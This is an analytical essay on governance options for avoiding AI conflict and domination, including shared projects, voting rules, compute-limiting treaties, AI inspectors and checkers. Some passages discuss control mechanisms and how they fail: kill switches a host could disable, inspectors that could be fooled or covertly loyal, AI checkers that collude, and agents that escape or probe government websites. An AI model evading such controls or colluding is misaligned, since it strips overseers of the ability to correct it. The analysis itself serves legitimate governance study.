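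The chess comparison also shows that a player gains an advantage by improving alone. Under the Elo rating system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 percent. That stays the same if both gain 200 points, but if only one does, that player's expected score rises to about 76 percent. The hypothesis is about broadly shared skills, so it is no reason for reassurance about a world in which one company or alliance has much better negotiating systems than everyone else.

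Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history that larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, rivalrous ones, as tribes gave way to cities and then to states. This is weaker support, because many states grew by conquest, and their success doesn't show that the people they conquered were better off. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups probably drove these changes, which suggests that people often learned to cooperate to defeat other groups.

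They propose looking for skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion, such as ways to verify that a statement is honest. Such skills should make it harder for one party to bully or deceive another, but the members of a cartel also benefit from being able to trust each other. The subsidized access that Hammond and colleagues mention would address exclusion more directly, since outsiders with good AI systems could form a rival coalition or bargain for a place in the existing one.

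## Can governments and developers prevent AI conflict without one of them dominating?

The case for a dominant actor also assumes that no alternative prevents conflict as well. But an alternative only has to be safer than an attempt to become dominant, even if secure dominance would be safer still. In the earlier illustration, a bid for dominance with a 60 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of starting a war left a total risk of about 24 percent. Suppose a treaty has an even chance of holding, and the risk of catastrophic conflict is 8 percent if it holds and 20 percent if it collapses. The total risk is then 14 percent, so on these invented numbers even an unreliable treaty is safer than the bid for dominance. The greater worry may be that one party takes over whatever arrangement the others have agreed to.

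### Merging the Western projects

A modest form of shared development would merge the AGI projects of the United States and its allies into one. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), this would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors.

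The race with China is more likely to lead to war than the race between companies, which have no armies, and it is unclear how a merger would affect it. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a long enough lead to pause at a dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. So a merger would mainly reduce rivalry between companies, and might make rivalry between states worse.

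Merging the projects would give control to a single project with close ties to the White House. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and it could bar the project from political lobbying. However, a company with competitors has to sell access to survive, while a monopoly would do so only as long as government policy required it. Forethought thinks that merging the projects is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but is very uncertain.

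### Votes and vetoes in an international project

If several governments owned a project together, as in one version of Torges's joint system, they would need rules for making decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent, Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent, so it could block any decision.

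For fourteen kinds of important decision, though, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. On some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could only delay them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would share 15 percent. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States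 would therefore need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

The headcount of founders is an important check because the United States could pass the two-thirds mark by itself. Other investors could buy 23 percent of the shares, but companies would get no votes for theirs. If companies bought all 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States, with 52 percent of the shares, would have about 68 percent of the votes (52/77).

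As *lit review of some international organisations* explains, a higher voting threshold makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states outvoted. An AI project's voting rules also determine what happens when its members can't agree. If the project needs a two-thirds vote to train a more powerful model, it pauses, but if it needs that vote to stop training, it continues. A cautious project would make training easier to stop than to start, but if any one member could stop it, a member with a secret project at home might use its veto to catch up.

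The members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, so they would have no rival systems to use against each other, but the conflict with outsiders would remain. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept that. Countries that did not join but also refrained from training frontier models would get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The Chinese government might still see this as an American bid for dominance, partly funded by allies. Outsiders would also have reason to doubt the promise, because the project might later be strong enough to break it without consequences.

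MacAskill and Hadshar think that the first AGI project might grow into a world government, which is one reason they want its rules to be explicitly temporary. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat did renegotiate its rules, and from 1973 the United States was limited to 40 percent of the votes. But the Americans had cared most about the early decisions and had always expected their technical lead to shrink. If their lead in AI were growing when the temporary rules expired, they would have less reason to give up votes, and their allies would be less able to insist.

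### Seizure by the host state

Votes are only useful if the winners can make the data centres' operators comply. The state that hosts the data centres could use its police or soldiers to seize them. The US government may not need force. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that it might be able to take direct control of AGI development under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private companies.

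Forethought's proposal includes protections against this. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and give each founding member a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founding members agreed.

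Nick Bostrom describes a kill switch that no country could use alone. Foreign governments each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only if enough messages arrive. If nine governments hold keys and the data centres need four messages, any six governments can shut them down by staying silent, but five can't.

These protections could fail. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the host might copy the weights while the model was in use. The host might also disable the kill switches. Using a kill switch would be sabotage, which could start the kind of conflict the project was meant to prevent. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the rules against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. The protections would probably work best before then, when a seizure would still deprive the host of its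 partners' chips, money and researchers.

### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests relying on property law instead of a new international organization. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide, including those of rival states, could buy shares. Investors would have a financial reason to oppose a seizure of the companies, and some of them would be influential people in the host country. Multinational companies use a similar tactic in countries with unreliable courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

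Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had an equal stake. Both figures indicate very high inequality, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to buy them for them.

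Control could also be held by far fewer people than ownership. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some carry 10 and some carry 1,000. If a company issued 999,000 shares with one vote each and 1,000 shares with 1,000 votes each, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have a majority of the votes with only 0.1 percent of the shares. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both kinds of share widely, but he also suggests that founders might get the most powerful ones.

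He hopes that rivals who can share the profits will have less reason to race or sabotage each other, but he concedes that the chance to invest is not enough today to make them abandon their own projects. A Chinese state fund might earn a fortune from an American superintelligence, but the money wouldn't protect China from an American attack.

Bostrom's model allows for several companies or only one, and he doesn't choose between them. Several companies would keep racing each other. The government might instead help one company buy or suppress its competitors, which could make that company a dominant actor. Promising never to nationalize it may also make it harder to restrain. The host government could still regulate the company and halt unsafe development, but it would have given up one way of stopping the directors if they tried to seize power for themselves.

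### A treaty that limits development

States could agree not to build superintelligence instead of sharing control over it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt that might last for decades. The halt is mainly meant to prevent an AI takeover, but it would also remove the reason for a preventive war over who gets superintelligence first.

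The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, Chinese developers could catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would ban developers from using more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and inspectors would have to approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

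The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. At full speed, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so it would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. But 100 such clusters, hidden and working together perfectly, would need only about a week. Inspectors would therefore have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity consumption, spies, and reports from whistleblowers, who could receive asylum abroad.

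Better software would gradually weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers could then train it without telling anyone. The treaty would therefore also restrict research. Governments would interview AI researchers and track their jobs, and medium-sized training runs could use only approved techniques.

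### Who would police the enforcers?

The agreement would give the United States and China a great deal of power over everyone else. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which would control the budget, appoint the head of a technical body and be able to veto that body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run, wherever it took place. States that refused to join couldn't get AI chips, and if they tried to build superintelligence, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to other ways of disrupting the project. If that meant attacking a data centre, enforcing the agreement could start a war.

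The two enforcers, the United States and China, would be much harder to police. Under the draft treaty, a state suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after every member of the Executive Council had approved the inspection. Each enforcer could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. To hold each other to the treaty, the two would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned, and on the threat of leaving the agreement.

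This is a joint hegemony rather than a unipolar outcome, because neither country could rule the other, but together they could restrict everyone else. It could become unipolar if one of them secretly built superintelligence while the other kept its word. If a secret project had a 40 percent chance of being discovered each year, it would have a 22 percent chance of finishing undetected if it took three years, and a 60 percent chance if it took one. The draft lets countries keep their existing chips so that people can keep using current AI systems, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a country that broke the agreement move quickly. If everyone dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

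They also accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers at home, because it would centralize AI infrastructure and let officials monitor researchers. But they argue that the current course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the first superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept the treaty if somebody is close to building a superintelligence they can control. Otherwise, the treaty would impose surveillance immediately to prevent a concentration of power that may be decades away. Narrow legal powers and independent oversight would help in either case.

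A halt also postpones the question of control. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously as one condition for ending the halt, but somebody would still have to decide who could vote in that project and where its data centres would be.

### Making attacks less rewarding

Better defences could protect several powers without a common authority. The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which presents the views of a funder called the Foresight Institute, recommends building computer systems from isolated parts, each with only the access it needs. That way, a hacker who breaks into one part can't take over the rest. The post's main example is seL4, a small operating-system core. Engineers have proved mathematically that it keeps the parts of a system isolated. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood an attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the American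 military research agency.

In the earlier example of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader attacked on day 12, three days before its rival's defence was ready. If new tools cut the time needed to prepare a defence from five days to one, the defence would be ready on day 11 and the attack would fail. Better defences would give the leader less reason to attack and would also protect weaker states from extortion by hackers.

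This only works if defence is possible. Scher and colleagues think at least one new technology will very likely be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Biological weapons are a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could get the new tools before defenders had secured everything.

The risk then depends heavily on how many people have such a weapon. If five governments could each release an engineered disease, and each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would be about 0.5 percent a year. With 1,000 such groups, it would be about 63 percent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also counts the spread of such capabilities as a danger of a multipolar world. One response is to divide control over advanced AI among several governments or companies while keeping the most dangerous capabilities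 away from everyone else. But then someone has to decide who is allowed to have them, which brings back some of the central control that a multipolar world was meant to avoid.

Defences can also help an attacker. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. If one AI power had excellent defences and its rivals had none, it could threaten them without fearing retaliation. Defensive technology therefore keeps power spread among rivals only if they get it at about the same time.

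### AI negotiators and inspectors

AI tools might also help rivals reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Even non-binding messages made war less common in Chupilkin's experiment. More ambitiously, a neutral AI mediator could take private information from each side and propose a deal without revealing it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a 2024 prototype, helped groups of people with different political views find statements they could agree on. Mediating between armed states would be much harder, partly because they would have more reason to lie.

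A mediator that only listens can't tell whether a state is bluffing. In the earlier example, the reluctant B would also tell a mediator that it was determined, if that got it a better deal.

An AI inspector that could check the facts might do better. It might let a state prove its strength without revealing its plans, which Japan couldn't do in 1904. If both sides trusted the inspector, it could examine secret files inside a sealed facility, answer one agreed question, such as whether a training run had exceeded a limit, and then delete what it had seen. This would help with private information, and also with commitment problems, because each side would find out sooner if the other broke its promise.

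Current AI systems aren't secure enough to serve as mediators or inspectors. A state might tamper with an inspector or learn how to fool it, and an inspector with a hidden loyalty would be disastrous. If one company supplied every mediator and inspector, it could tilt agreements in its own favour and learn everyone's secrets. Rivals might therefore insist on building the system together, or on each running its own inspector. The same tools could also help companies fix prices, or help plotters organize a coup in secret.

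### Using AI systems to check one another

A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that AI systems with unrelated designs could supervise each other, because they would be less likely to collude to deceive people. The commenter adds that if two superintelligences fought, humans might be able to help the friendlier one win, even if they couldn't defeat either on their own. But more systems also make it more likely that at least one is dangerous.

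How well such checks work depends on how many objections it takes to block a plan. Suppose three independent checkers each object to 80 percent of dangerous plans and 5 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous plans blocked | Safe plans blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single checker decides | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three can block | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must object | 89.6% | 0.7% |

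Letting any one of three checkers block a plan is the safest rule but also the slowest, and a government might be tempted to ignore it in a crisis. Having three checkers would also help less if they shared the same flaws or colluded.

Such checks are best suited to stopping an AI takeover or a coup, and would do less to prevent a war between two governments whose AI systems were all obedient. Rival governments could each supply a checker for a shared system, much as Scher and colleagues' treaty would send both American and Chinese inspectors to the same data centre. But whoever can replace the checkers effectively controls them, so the governments would also have to share the power to replace them.

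### Diplomatic and industry steps in 2026

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The channel might prevent an accidental war. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for example, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. Talks do not themselves spread or concentrate control over AI, but they could lead to an agreement that does.

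On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers how American companies behave, so it does little about conflict between states. It also leaves control with the companies, although auditors might spread some knowledge of what is happening inside them. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. This could concentrate control in the White House if the appointee had real power and answered only to the president, but the accord itself has no legal force.

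Some people inside the industry want to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that people who had recently left AI companies were among the witnesses at a hearing on 5 October.

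Independent evaluators would spread control slightly, because company leaders would find it harder to hide what their systems could do. An agreement between the leading companies on the pace of development might slow a dangerous race, but it could also concentrate control by working like a cartel that kept newcomers out. A public authority could reduce that risk by setting the limits itself and applying them to everyone.

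Voluntary restraint is also fragile. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). OpenAI did pause training of its latest models in September after its agents probed government websites, but its competitors did not have to wait. Governments could impose a common limit, but the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) suggests that the US government is unlikely to do so soon.
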